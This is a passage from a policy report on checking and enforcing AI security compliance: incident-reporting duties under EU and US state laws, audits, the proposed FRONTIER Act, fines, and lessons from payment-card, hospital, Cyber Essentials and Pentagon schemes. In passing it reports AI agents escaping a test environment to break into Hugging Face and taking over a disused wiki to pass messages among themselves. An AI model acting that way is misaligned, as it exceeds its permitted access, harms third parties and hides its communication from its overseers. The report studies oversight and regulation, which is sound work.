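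American states set their own reporting deadlines, such as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, but these apply to few kinds of incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) notes that California, New York and Illinois use the same four categories of reportable incident, three of which require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If a frontier model's weights were stolen, the developer could have no duty to report the theft under these laws until someone was hurt.

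None of this guarantees that other companies hear about an attack in time to protect themselves. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) is an entry in a public incident monitor. The monitor relies on news coverage, so it can't include an attack that nobody has publicised. If a dataset turns out to be poisoned, the people who most need to know are the other developers who trained on it. A programme should require the organisation that finds the poison to warn the regulator, the dataset's publisher and any users it knows of.

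### Whether EU law required a report on Hugging Face

OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. CEP's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* notes that the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market and ties the reporting duty to market access. OpenAI says an unreleased model was responsible for much of the activity. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* argues that the duty did apply, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also conclude that the incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be.

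The argument for reporting seems stronger here because an exemption for testing before release doesn't naturally cover a model already on sale, as GPT-5.6 Sol was. If OpenAI had tested only the research model, the same damage to Hugging Face might not have triggered the duty to report. The exemption also doesn't cover testing in "real world conditions", so a regulator could argue that it ended when the agents left the test environment. A developer could reply that it never meant to test anything in the real world.

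An incident may also fall outside the reporting rules because it did too little harm. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* notes that the Act counts an incident as serious only if harm has happened, not if it might have. Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials, but an agent that broke in, read a few files and left might cause no "serious" harm. OpenAI has signed the code of practice, which covers cybersecurity breaches, but a developer that hasn't signed could rely on the narrower reading of "serious incident".

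Two other incidents show how uncertain this is. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months and wrote roughly 18,000 posts there, mostly to pass messages to each other. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that OpenAI had not filed a report on the wiki incident or on another involving the software registry RubyGems. The Next Web reports that the Commission has confirmed receiving a report about the wiki but won't say when it arrived. The investigation is still open. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, says the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on how many incidents they have had and where these affected the EU.

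Arnold and Llerena would require reports on unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or security failures, even when nobody has been harmed and the model is unreleased. To limit the burden, they suggest that developers send a simple notice first and the details later if a full report would interfere with containing the incident. A compliance programme could make this rule easier to apply by requiring a notice whenever a developer's agent enters an outside system without permission, or an outsider gets into the systems that hold the developer's model weights or training data.

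Even under that rule, the deadline starts only when the company becomes aware of the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time than a careful one and may never have to report at all. Outside researchers, not OpenAI, found the activity on the wiki. The regulator should therefore accept reports from victims and researchers too. When one of them notices an attack first, the regulator should ask the developer for its earlier alerts.

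## Checking compliance and enforcing it

A compliance programme needs a way to find missing controls before an attack, because an incident report comes too late to prevent the incident. It also needs consequences serious enough that companies fix missing controls without waiting to be caught.

### Four ways to check one control

Suppose a developer must have a second employee approve every request for direct access to its model weights. A programme could check this by self-declaration, outside assessment, government inspection or continuous monitoring.

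Self-declaration is the cheapest way to check compliance. Staff review the access records and an executive signs a statement that the company complies, which might take a few days. The executive could lie, but is more likely to rely on a report from a manager who looked only at the written policy. A declaration is more reliable if the signer has to name the records that someone examined, and if the regulator can punish a false statement even when no attack follows.

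An outside assessor would read the policy, interview staff and compare a sample of logged accesses with the approvals. This probably takes weeks, and staff have to find the documents. The company knows when the assessor is coming, so it can tidy up first. It may also influence what the assessment covers. If the assessment leaves out a research cluster that holds a copy of the model weights, the assessor can write an accurate report that misses the main problem.

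Government inspectors can examine the same evidence, and a legislature can let them arrive unannounced and demand documents. In October the US Federal Trade Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report. But that demand came after the incidents, and a regulator rarely has enough staff to visit everyone beforehand. Suppose it inspects one company in 20 each year, chosen at random. A company that ignores the approval rule for three years faces this risk:

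chance of at least one inspection = 1 − 0.95^3 ≈ 14%

Many companies would take that bet. Inspectors can improve the odds by concentrating on companies with valuable weights, past incidents or suspiciously perfect declarations.

In continuous monitoring, software tests the control all the time, for example by checking that every access to the weights has a matching approval. Setting it up could take months, but each further check takes almost no work. It would catch a company that switched the rule off in February and back on just before its yearly assessment. The company can still cheat by leaving a server unconnected to the monitoring software, and the software can't detect whether the second employee read the request before approving it or whether a suitability test was honest. A live feed of security settings would also be very useful to anyone who broke into the regulator's systems,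 so the company should keep the data and let an assessor query it.

A sensible programme would ask every covered organisation for a declaration, monitor the controls that leave a digital trace, and reserve outside assessors for systems where an attack could do serious harm. Inspectors could repeat a few of the assessors' checks, because assessors who know their work may be checked have a reason to do it properly.

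### What EU providers can assess themselves

A provider of a high-risk system must complete a "conformity assessment" under the EU's AI Act before selling it. For most stand-alone uses, including recruitment, credit and education, the provider does this itself:

1. It checks that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. It compares the system's technical documentation with the Act's requirements, including the security duty in Article 15.
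3. It checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.
4. It signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system.

The provider must keep the documentation for ten years, but outsiders might never read it. National authorities can ask for the documentation and the training data. They can also demand the source code if other ways of checking have failed.

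Biometric systems are a partial exception, because their providers need a notified body (an assessment firm that a member state has approved) unless they have fully applied the harmonised standards. AI in a regulated product goes through that product's existing assessment, so the tumour detector would go to the notified body that examines it as a medical device.

The EU limited outside assessment partly because existing certifiers knew product safety much better than AI. That concern was reasonable, but the resulting rules don't closely match the risk of attack. A company that screens millions of job applicants can choose its own poisoning test, set the pass mark, run the test and declare that it passed. A security programme that copies this model should at least require providers to file the test results and pass marks with the declaration, so that an authority can compare providers without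 investigating each one.

### Three state laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have built their frontier AI laws on largely the same text. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York copied its framework requirements from California, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' frameworks and transparency reports as identical. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, follows the same pattern and adds an audit.

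In all three states, a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". Catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The framework covers ten topics, including how the developer tests for dangerous abilities, uses outside evaluators, responds to incidents and manages risks from models it uses internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

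One of the ten topics is security, and the developer must describe how it protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This covers both tampering and theft, whether by a bribed engineer or a foreign hacker. But the clause doesn't specify how strong the protection must be. Anthropic has published that its controls aren't designed to stop sophisticated insiders, and a developer could probably satisfy the clause with a description like that. The clause also leaves out training data and attacks through a model's inputs, so these laws require security compliance for only part of what an attacker might target.

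| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
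| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by Pozza, Scott and White, calls New York's shorter reporting deadline a marked departure from California's. But neither deadline applies to the theft of a model's weights if nobody has been hurt.

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the penalties. A developer is liable if it breaks its own framework or makes a materially false statement about following it, unless it made the statement reasonably and in good faith. Developers can redact parts of the published framework to protect their cybersecurity, so the security section may be the least informative part.

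Illinois could also get evidence from a developer's own staff, who may know about a cluster that nobody mentioned to the assessor. The bill bars developers from retaliating against employees who work on these risks and report violations to the state. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. New York's legislators removed similar protections from their bill before passing it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

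### Whether New York requires an audit

Some guides to New York's RAISE Act describe a yearly independent audit and others report that there is none, because they cover different versions of the law. Both descriptions were accurate when written. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) covers the version the governor signed in December 2025, which required large developers to hire an independent auditor each year and publish a redacted report.

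The governor had already negotiated an amendment and signed it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaces the 2025 article with a new one. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and none of the new article's ten sections requires an audit.

Large developers in New York must still describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved with each new model. A developer could apparently meet the second requirement by disclosing that no outside evaluators were involved. The state's new oversight office can make rules, including further reporting requirements, but it is unclear whether this power allows it to impose audits.

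### What the Illinois auditor will examine

From January 2028, a large frontier developer in Illinois has to hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the framework and transparency requirements. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", lists material deviations and the reasons for them, and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must also explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

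In Illinois, the auditor gets access to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises without taking notes, which protects secrets but makes it harder for another expert to check the auditor's work. Illinois doesn't expressly give the auditor access to staff or computer systems. A developer could argue that it must show the auditor its access policy and logs, but doesn't have to let the auditor log in and test whether the server rejects a request that lacks a second approval.

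The state may learn less than the auditor, because developers send it the redacted report and can still redact trade secrets and security details when officials ask to see more. A regulator can't do much about findings on weight security that it can't read. It would be better to let a few cleared officials read the whole report at the developer's offices, under the same restrictions as the auditor.

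### When the developer wrote the standard

Two developers with equally bad security can get different audit results if one made more specific promises. If both let an engineer copy model weights ten times without a second approval, an honest auditor would report ten deviations at the company that had promised that two people would approve every access, and perhaps none at the company that had promised to "take appropriate steps to control access".

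This kind of audit can show whether a developer kept its promises, but not whether they were good enough. It can also penalise the more careful company. A developer that expects a bad report can weaken the promise first, as long as it publishes the change and a justification.

Auditors can make audit reports more useful by describing what the developer did as well as whether it complied. Readers can learn something about security from a finding such as "Engineers copied the weights ten times without a second approval", regardless of what the developer promised. The more complete solution is for someone other than the developer to set minimum requirements, which Congress has been considering.

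### Independent verification in the FRONTIER Act

The *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill usually called the FRONTIER Act, would create two separate checks. Every large frontier developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework, much like the audit in Illinois but with access to staff and systems. The very largest developers would also need a verifier, licensed by the Department of Commerce, to judge whether the framework and protections are adequate.

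Verification would work as follows:

1. At least every six months, the verifier sends an assessment to the developer and to Commerce at the same time, so the developer can't get the wording softened before the government sees it.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier how it will correct any problems.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives an opinion on whether those corrections are enough.
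4. Within 30 days of the assessment, the developer sends Commerce the main findings and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted copy of the assessment.

If new information overturns an earlier conclusion, the verifier has seven days to report it. If the verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then temporarily suspend work on the model or its use.

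The bill would also fix two weaknesses in the state laws. The Commerce Department would write minimum requirements for every framework, including its security section, and developers would have to report a theft of model weights within 72 hours even if nobody was hurt.

But verifiers would find the standard very difficult to apply, because protection counts as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An assessor who can tell whether criminals could steal the weights may not know what the model is worth to the economy. A very useful model could also pass the test with weak security, even when better security would cost little. Verifiers would do better with a test closer to RAND's security levels, such as whether the developer can stop a criminal syndicate.

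The bill would penalise a developer that refused access or failed to respond to an assessment, but it wouldn't directly penalise one that declined to make the recommended corrections. Commerce would have to decide in regulations when corrections become compulsory, and much of the scheme's force would depend on that decision.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It came out of a broader draft called the Great American AI Act (Baeza Garcia, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). In late August, a Democratic member was pressing for a committee session in September and, after the Hugging Face break-in, for new language on containing models (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment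 language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

None of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor as of 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Efforts to pass binding safeguards also stalled in the Senate that month (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). There is no sign that the FRONTIER Act has had a floor vote since, and it will lapse if this Congress ends in early January without passing it. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear what their AI legislation will look like. A new version of the Act would reopen the argument over federal rules, because the current one would override state laws on the same subjects, including the Illinois audit.

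### Who pays the assessor and who is qualified

In Illinois, the developer chooses its auditor and pays the bill. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. These rules stop the crudest conflicts of interest, but an auditor that reports serious problems can still lose next year's contract. The pressure is unusually strong here because so few companies are large frontier developers. An auditor with two equal clients would lose half its income if one of them left. (Payment-card and defence assessors have long worked for the companies they assess, so there is a record to learn from.)

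A regulator could assign the auditor instead, or require multi-year contracts that the developer can't end early. The regulator could also pay the auditor. New York and Illinois already plan to divide the cost of administering their laws among the large developers, and they could add the auditors' fees to that charge.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would still choose its verifier, but Commerce would have to revoke the verifier's licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer hadn't fixed it. That gives verifiers a strong reason to report problems. However, victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, so a careless verifier would risk only its licence. Without some protection from lawsuits, though, few firms might be willing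 to do work in which one mistake could bankrupt them.

Qualified auditors may be harder to find than honest ones. Illinois and the federal bill both call for auditors with access to experts in the "safety" of frontier models. An expert in testing whether a model helps to design weapons may know little about protecting a data centre, so a programme that covers weight security should require security expertise separately. Many of the people with both kinds of expertise probably work for the developers, used to, or hope to. The federal bill's drafters seem to have expected a shortage. The verification duty wouldn't start until a year after Commerce had licensed a verifier able to take on a client, and Congress's auditor would report every year on whether there were enough verifiers and how independent they were.

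The number of assessors a programme needs depends mostly on whom it covers. Suppose five developers each need two assessments a year, and each assessment takes ten specialists three months. That would occupy 25 specialists full-time. If the programme also required a yearly outside assessment of 5,000 high-risk systems, at 40 working days each, it would need about 900 more people. (All these figures are invented.) A country could plausibly train the first group within a year or two. If it required the 5,000 assessments before it had enough assessors, the result would be long queues or very superficial work.

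### What fines change

A fine deters a company only if it expects to pay more by breaking the rule than by following it:

expected fine = probability of being caught × fine

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer has promised to keep its weights on a separate network, which costs $5 million a year. If Illinois treated the broken promise as one first violation, the maximum fine would be $1 million, so breaking the promise would save money even if the state was certain to find out. Under the FRONTIER Act, each day would count as a separate violation. After 200 days the maximum would be $200 million, so even a 10% chance of being caught would give an expected fine of up to $20 million.

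Under the AI Act, authorities will be able to fine the provider of a high-risk system up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. The cap is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and small companies have a lower cap. Actual fines may be far below these limits.

Fines also change behaviour in ways that legislators don't want. If a state fines companies for breaking their own promises, they will promise less, and if it fines them for every weakness they discover, they will search less hard for them. A programme should therefore fine a company much less for a failure it found, reported and fixed than for the same failure kept hidden.

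### Lost contracts and lawsuits

Losing a contract can cost a company more than a fine. A vendor that earns $40 million a year from a government agency has good reason to spend $2 million, before bidding, on the security the contract requires. The threat of losing a contract works only on companies that want the business, and only if the agency could manage without them. An agency whose staff rely on one supplier's model every day may prefer to give that supplier more time to comply.

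Contracts also give self-declarations more force. Under the US False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's losses, and an employee who exposes the fraud can receive a share of the money recovered. A false statement about security can make a claim for payment false, which should make executives more careful about what they sign.

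Lawsuits after an attack work more slowly and less predictably. Neither New York nor Illinois lets victims sue for a breach of its frontier law, although they can still sue under other laws. A victim usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A patient might be able to show this if a hospital's compromised detector missed their tumour. It would be very hard for the victim of a cyberattack carried out with a model stolen two years earlier, who may never find out which model was used. Liability therefore gives companies more reason to protect their customers than to protect strangers. As with suitability tests, it also makes companies wary of putting findings in writing.

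### Ohio's reward for compliance

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 encourages good security by offering companies a legal defence rather than by imposing penalties. If hackers steal personal information from a company and the victims sue, claiming that it lacked reasonable security, the company can defend itself by proving that it had a written cybersecurity programme and followed it. The programme must reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, SP 800-53 or the ISO 27000 standards. How extensive the programme must be depends on the company's size and resources and on how sensitive its information is.

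An online shop that loses its customers' details doesn't qualify for Ohio's legal defence if it followed only the payment-card standard, because Ohio accepts that standard only in combination with another framework. If the shop also followed the NIST framework, it would show the court its risk assessments, access reviews and staff training records from before the breach. A programme that existed only on paper wouldn't help. If NIST had revised its framework, the shop would have had a year to adopt the changes.

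The scheme costs the state very little because it is voluntary and no assessor inspects the companies. It gives companies a reason to adopt a framework and keep good records, since they have to prove their case later. But nobody checks compliance until after a breach, and companies that don't expect lawsuits have little reason to take part. The defence also applies only to negligence and similar claims, not to breach of contract. When it succeeds, customers who might otherwise have won compensation bear the loss themselves.

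Ohio's law wouldn't protect the vendor of a poisoned tumour detector, because altering a model isn't a theft of personal information. A state could extend this protection to AI by listing frameworks that cover poisoning, stolen weights and hostile inputs. It should name specific frameworks, because a vendor that only had to show "reasonable conformity" to one it wrote itself could gain legal protection by promising very little. The state could also require an outside assessment within the year before the attack, so that companies seeking protection from lawsuits would have their security checked while there was still time to fix it.

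## What earlier security rules achieved and what they cost

Nobody appears to have measured whether security rules for AI reduce attacks on AI systems, and the rules are too new for anyone to have had much chance to. Some of the main ones, such as the EU's high-risk duties and the Illinois audits, haven't started. Researchers have tested particular defences, but those tests don't show whether a rule works, because companies can let a required defence lapse. The best available evidence comes from older rules on ordinary computer security.

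### How the payment-card standard works

Comiter modelled his proposal on the payment-card standard. Visa, Mastercard and three other card companies founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006 to maintain the standard. It has 12 broad requirements, such as encrypting card numbers sent over public networks, each divided into many detailed controls.

How closely a business is checked depends on how many card payments it takes. Under Visa's scheme, a merchant with more than six million payments a year needs quarterly network scans and a yearly on-site assessment, usually by an outside, Council-approved firm. Merchants in the three lower tiers, which include nearly all shops, mostly fill in a self-assessment questionnaire.

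Card companies enforce the PCI rules through contracts. No government agency is involved, and the PCI Security Standards Council (2018) points out that it doesn't enforce compliance itself. The card companies fine the bank that handles a merchant's payments, and the bank passes the fine on to the merchant. In the worst case, the merchant can no longer take cards. The threat works because a few companies control card payments, which almost every shop needs.

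### Companies that pass and then lapse

Verizon, which sells assessments, publishes figures on how many organisations still meet every requirement when checked between yearly assessments. In its 2015 survey, 80% failed this interim check, according to Digital Transactions. Full compliance rose to 55.4% in 2016 but fell to 27.9% by 2019, as Security Management's *Payment Problems* shows. In *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020), Verizon blames a lack of long-term strategy and commitment from business leaders.

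These figures come from assessments that organisations bought, not from a random sample. They also count an organisation as non-compliant if it misses a single control, so those outside the 27.9% were not necessarily unprotected. A better measure is how many controls the failing companies lacked. Verizon's *2017 Payment Security Report Executive Summary* (2017) found that this gap had widened even as more companies passed.

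Two famous breaches hit companies that had recently passed their security assessments. Heartland Payment Systems, which processed card payments for shops, passed in April 2008. Attackers had entered its corporate network some months earlier through SQL injection, an old and fixable website flaw. They later reached the payment system and stole around 130 million card numbers. Visa took Heartland off its list of compliant companies only after the breach became public.

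Target was certified as meeting the payment card industry's security standard in September 2013. About two months later, attackers used a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor to get into its network, then installed software on its tills that copied 40 million card numbers. Target's detection system raised alerts, but staff didn't act on them in time. OpenAI's staff similarly let a test continue after an alert in June 2026.

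The card industry usually replies that a breached company can't have been compliant when the attack happened. Verizon's investigations seem to support this. It examined nearly 300 card breaches from 2010 to 2016 and found none at an organisation that was fully compliant at the time. If one organisation in five was compliant and compliance made no difference, about 60 of those breaches would have been at compliant organisations.

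If investigators find that every breached company was non-compliant, either compliance protects organisations extremely well, or investigators are stricter after a breach than assessors are before one. The second explanation probably accounts for much of the result. An investigator knows how the attackers got in and can look for the control that should have stopped them. With hundreds of controls in the standard, one will nearly always be missing. And if every breached company counts as non-compliant, no breach can be evidence that the standard is too weak.

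An AI programme can avoid this problem by requiring assessors to keep their evidence. After a breach, investigators could find out whether the company let a control lapse, the assessor missed a fault, or the company met every requirement and the attack still succeeded. Only the third case is a reason to change the requirements.

### Whether telling people about breaches reduces harm

The card standard's effect is hard to measure because it applies to every business that takes cards, which leaves no businesses to compare them with. Breach-notification laws are easier to study because US states adopted them at different times, so researchers can compare states that had a law with states that didn't have one yet.

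Data breach notification laws require a company to tell people when it loses their personal information. According to *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024), the laws are meant to make companies improve their security, mainly by threatening their reputation and sales but also by exposing them to lawsuits. Customers who receive a notice can also protect themselves, for example by cancelling a card.

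In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used reports to the US Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that disclosure laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. Shostack, in *Please read more carefully*, describes an earlier draft with no statistically significant effect, and Schneier, in *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, reports an earlier estimate of about 2%.

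The estimate changed so much between drafts that it should be treated as rough. The data also count reports of identity theft, and a person who has just received a breach notice may be more likely to spot a theft and report it, which would make the law look less effective than it is. Romanosky and colleagues attribute no more than 35% of known cases to corporate breaches, so any effect on those cases is hard to see in the total. Shostack objected to a headline that treated the early draft as proof that the law had failed, because the data may not have been good enough to show an effect.

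Later research has questioned whether looking for one average effect makes sense. The study described in Public Citizen's *Study examines whether data breach notification laws work* notes that the laws differ in whether companies must also tell a regulator, who can enforce the law, and how likely harm must be before a notice is due. *Sound and Fury* describes the whole question as far from settled.

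### Hospitals that adopt security for show

Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) studied whether US hospitals with more security technology had fewer breaches. They followed more than 5,000 hospitals from 2005 to 2013, a period with 938 recorded breaches.

A hospital adopts a security practice substantively if the practice changes how people work, and symbolically if the hospital mainly wants to look respectable to regulators, patients or other hospitals. Two hospitals might buy the same system for logging who opens patient records, but only in the first kind does someone read the logs and ask a clerk why she opened a neighbour's file.

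Contrary to the researchers' prediction, more security technology did not by itself mean fewer breaches. It helped hospitals that adopted it substantively, though only after some time, while symbolic adoption made the same spending less effective. Smaller hospitals and those in smaller hospital groups were among those more likely to adopt it symbolically.

The study's weakness is that nobody visited the hospitals to see who read the logs. The researchers used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by their characteristics and pattern of breaches, and interpreted one group as symbolic. A small hospital might do worse because it can't afford specialists rather than because it is pretending. The study also depends on breaches that someone discovered and reported, and good monitoring finds more breaches.

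The US government paid hospitals to adopt electronic records if they declared that they met certain standards, including analysing their security risks. In a 2018 paper, Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson matched hospitals that made the declaration with similar ones that hadn't, and compared how their breaches changed. The declaring hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the next year. Accidental breaches by their own staff rose and later fell. Matching can't rule out unrecorded differences, such as a new head of IT, but the study is some evidence that even a signed declaration can have an effect, and that the effect can fade.

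The lesson for AI programmes is to avoid judging vendors by how many security tools they have, because a vendor can buy a filter that scans for poisoned data and ignore everything it flags. An assessor should ask what the vendor did about the last ten warnings.

### Cyber Essentials and the 92% figure

The UK government's Cyber Essentials scheme, which began in 2014, is one of the simplest security certifications. It covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, software updates, limits on who can log in to what, and malware protection. For the ordinary certificate, which costs a small firm a few hundred pounds, an organisation answers a questionnaire and an assessor reviews the answers. For Cyber Essentials Plus, the assessor also tests the organisation's machines.

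At the tenth anniversary of the Cyber Essentials scheme, the UK government announced that certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance. Organisations choose whether to apply, so this figure does not prove that the scheme improves security, although the government said it did. The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 organisations held a certificate, out of more than 5 million that could have. The fewer than 1% with certificates are probably more careful than the rest in many other ways.

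Certified firms could make far fewer claims than other firms even if the certificate changed nothing. Suppose, as an invented example, that careful firms make 1 claim per 1,000 firms each year and careless firms make 16. If all the certified firms are careful and three quarters of the others are careless, certified firms will make about 92% fewer claims per firm.

claims per 1,000 uncertified firms = (0.75 × 16) + (0.25 × 1) = 12.25

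In this example, the certified firms make 1 claim per 1,000, which is 92% fewer, even though the certificate had no effect. The example needs fairly extreme assumptions, and the five controls block common attacks, so the scheme probably does some good, but we can't tell from the 92% figure how much.

A case study from the NCSC partly avoids the problem. A large British wealth manager asked all of its more than 2,800 partner businesses, including careless ones, to get Cyber Essentials Plus, and security incidents fell by around 80%. But the study had no comparison group, and a company worried enough to ask this of its partners may have made other improvements at the same time. It may also have started after an unusually bad year, in which case some of the fall would have happened anyway.

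### The Pentagon's certification scheme

Since 2017, the Pentagon has required contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified information to follow a NIST standard with 110 security requirements. For years it mostly accepted their claims of compliance without checking. In 2022, the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed ten research contractors and found all of them in violation, according to CSIS's *What the CMMC Pause Means for the Defense Industrial Base*. Government assessors had examined only 357 organisations by October 2024, according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), while the Pentagon buys from about 200,000 companies.

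The Pentagon announced CMMC in 2019 to check what contractors were declaring. The scheme has three levels, described in GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026).

| Level | Information the contractor handles | Requirements | Planned check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Self-assessment every year |
| 2 | Sensitive unclassified information | 110 | Self-assessment or outside assessor every three years, depending on the information |
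| 3 | The most critical information of that kind | 134 | Government assessors every three years |

At every level, the contractor also has to confirm each year that it still complies. At Level 2, a contractor that scores at least 80% can get a conditional pass, but it can postpone only some requirements and must meet those within 180 days. An AI programme could copy this rule to give companies time to fix small faults without passing companies that have serious ones.

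The scheme has taken far longer to introduce than planned. The Pentagon issued a first rule in September 2020, received about 750 comments, and started a review within months. It announced a simpler version in November 2021, but the final rule took until October 2024 and didn't start to appear in contracts until November 2025. Outside assessments were due to become a common condition of contracts in November 2026, but the Pentagon suspended that phase in July 2026. As a result, most contractors are still assessing themselves seven years after the scheme was announced.

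One reason was a shortage of assessors. CSIS counts 92 approved assessment firms and 633 certified assessors in late 2025, and DefenseScoop's *DOD halts cybersecurity requirements for CMMC Phase 2* reports that more than 100,000 companies would have needed them. If each assessment took three people two weeks, an assumption made only for illustration, the 633 assessors could work in 211 teams and complete about 5,300 assessments a year. The first round would then take about 19 years, although each certificate lasts only three. GAO had warned in March that the Pentagon had no documented plan for such a shortage, and that issuing waivers instead could undermine the scheme.

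The shortage was worse because the requirements spread further than the Pentagon intended. It had expected Level 1 to be enough for most small businesses. But according to CSIS, large contractors weren't sure what information they might later share with suppliers, so they demanded Level 2 from many that held nothing sensitive. The same could easily happen with AI. If a carmaker is responsible for the security of its stop-sign detector, its lawyers may demand the full set of controls from the firm that supplies the camera lens.

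SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026) reports that the Pentagon asked for comments on the scheme and received more than 1,100 responses, over half of which supported the pause. The Pentagon's chief information officer wants the scheme to rely less on assessments at a single point in time. Reliance on such assessments is also the main weakness in the record of the payment-card rules. By late October, a task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). Because the Pentagon suspended outside assessments before they became widespread, nobody knows whether they would have made suppliers harder to attack.

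### Why cost estimates differ so much

Official estimates for a small defence contractor run from $6,000 to almost $600,000, mainly because they count different things.

| Source and type of check | Small firm | Larger firm | What the estimate covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, Level 1 | Nearly $6,000 a year | About $4,000 a year | Self-assessment and declaration |
| Pentagon, Level 2 with an outside assessor | About $102,000 | Up to about $118,000 | Preparation, assessment and declaration |
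| SBA, self-assessment | About $388,600 | No estimate | Total cost of compliance |
| SBA, outside assessor | About $593,800 | No estimate | Total cost of compliance |

Only about $31,000 of the Pentagon's $102,000 estimate would go to the assessor, according to CSIS. The contractor would spend the rest on gathering evidence, writing documents and taking part in the assessment. The Pentagon left out the cost of the security itself, such as encryption, new login systems and staff to run them. According to DefenseScoop, it reasoned that contractors had been required to have these controls since 2017, so the costs "should already have been incurred".

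The higher figures come from the SBA (2026), the US government's agency for small businesses, which had pressed for the suspension and so had a reason to count every cost. Its estimates suggest that most of the money doesn't go on outside assessment. A firm that assesses itself still pays $388,600, about two thirds of what a firm with an outside assessor pays. On these figures, dropping outside assessment would save a contractor only about a third of the cost, unless it also skipped the controls.

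The Pentagon estimated that the whole scheme would cost about $4 billion a year, as GAO noted in 2024. By July 2026, Pentagon officials were quoting more than $7 billion a year for small and medium-sized firms alone.

The costs also fall unevenly. In *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits*, Stone (2026) reports that small suppliers said they were reconsidering defence work because of bills of hundreds of thousands of dollars and long waits for an assessor. A firm that has never had a defence contract must pay for its security before it can win one, while an established rival can spread the cost over its existing contracts. CSIS suggests loans that firms repay through later contracts, and notes that Connecticut, Massachusetts and Oregon already offer grants.

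There is much less evidence for AI. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification, or 5% to 9% of the system's price in total. The estimate doesn't list security costs separately, and nobody can yet compare it with actual costs. The Pentagon's experience is a reason to expect actual costs to be higher.

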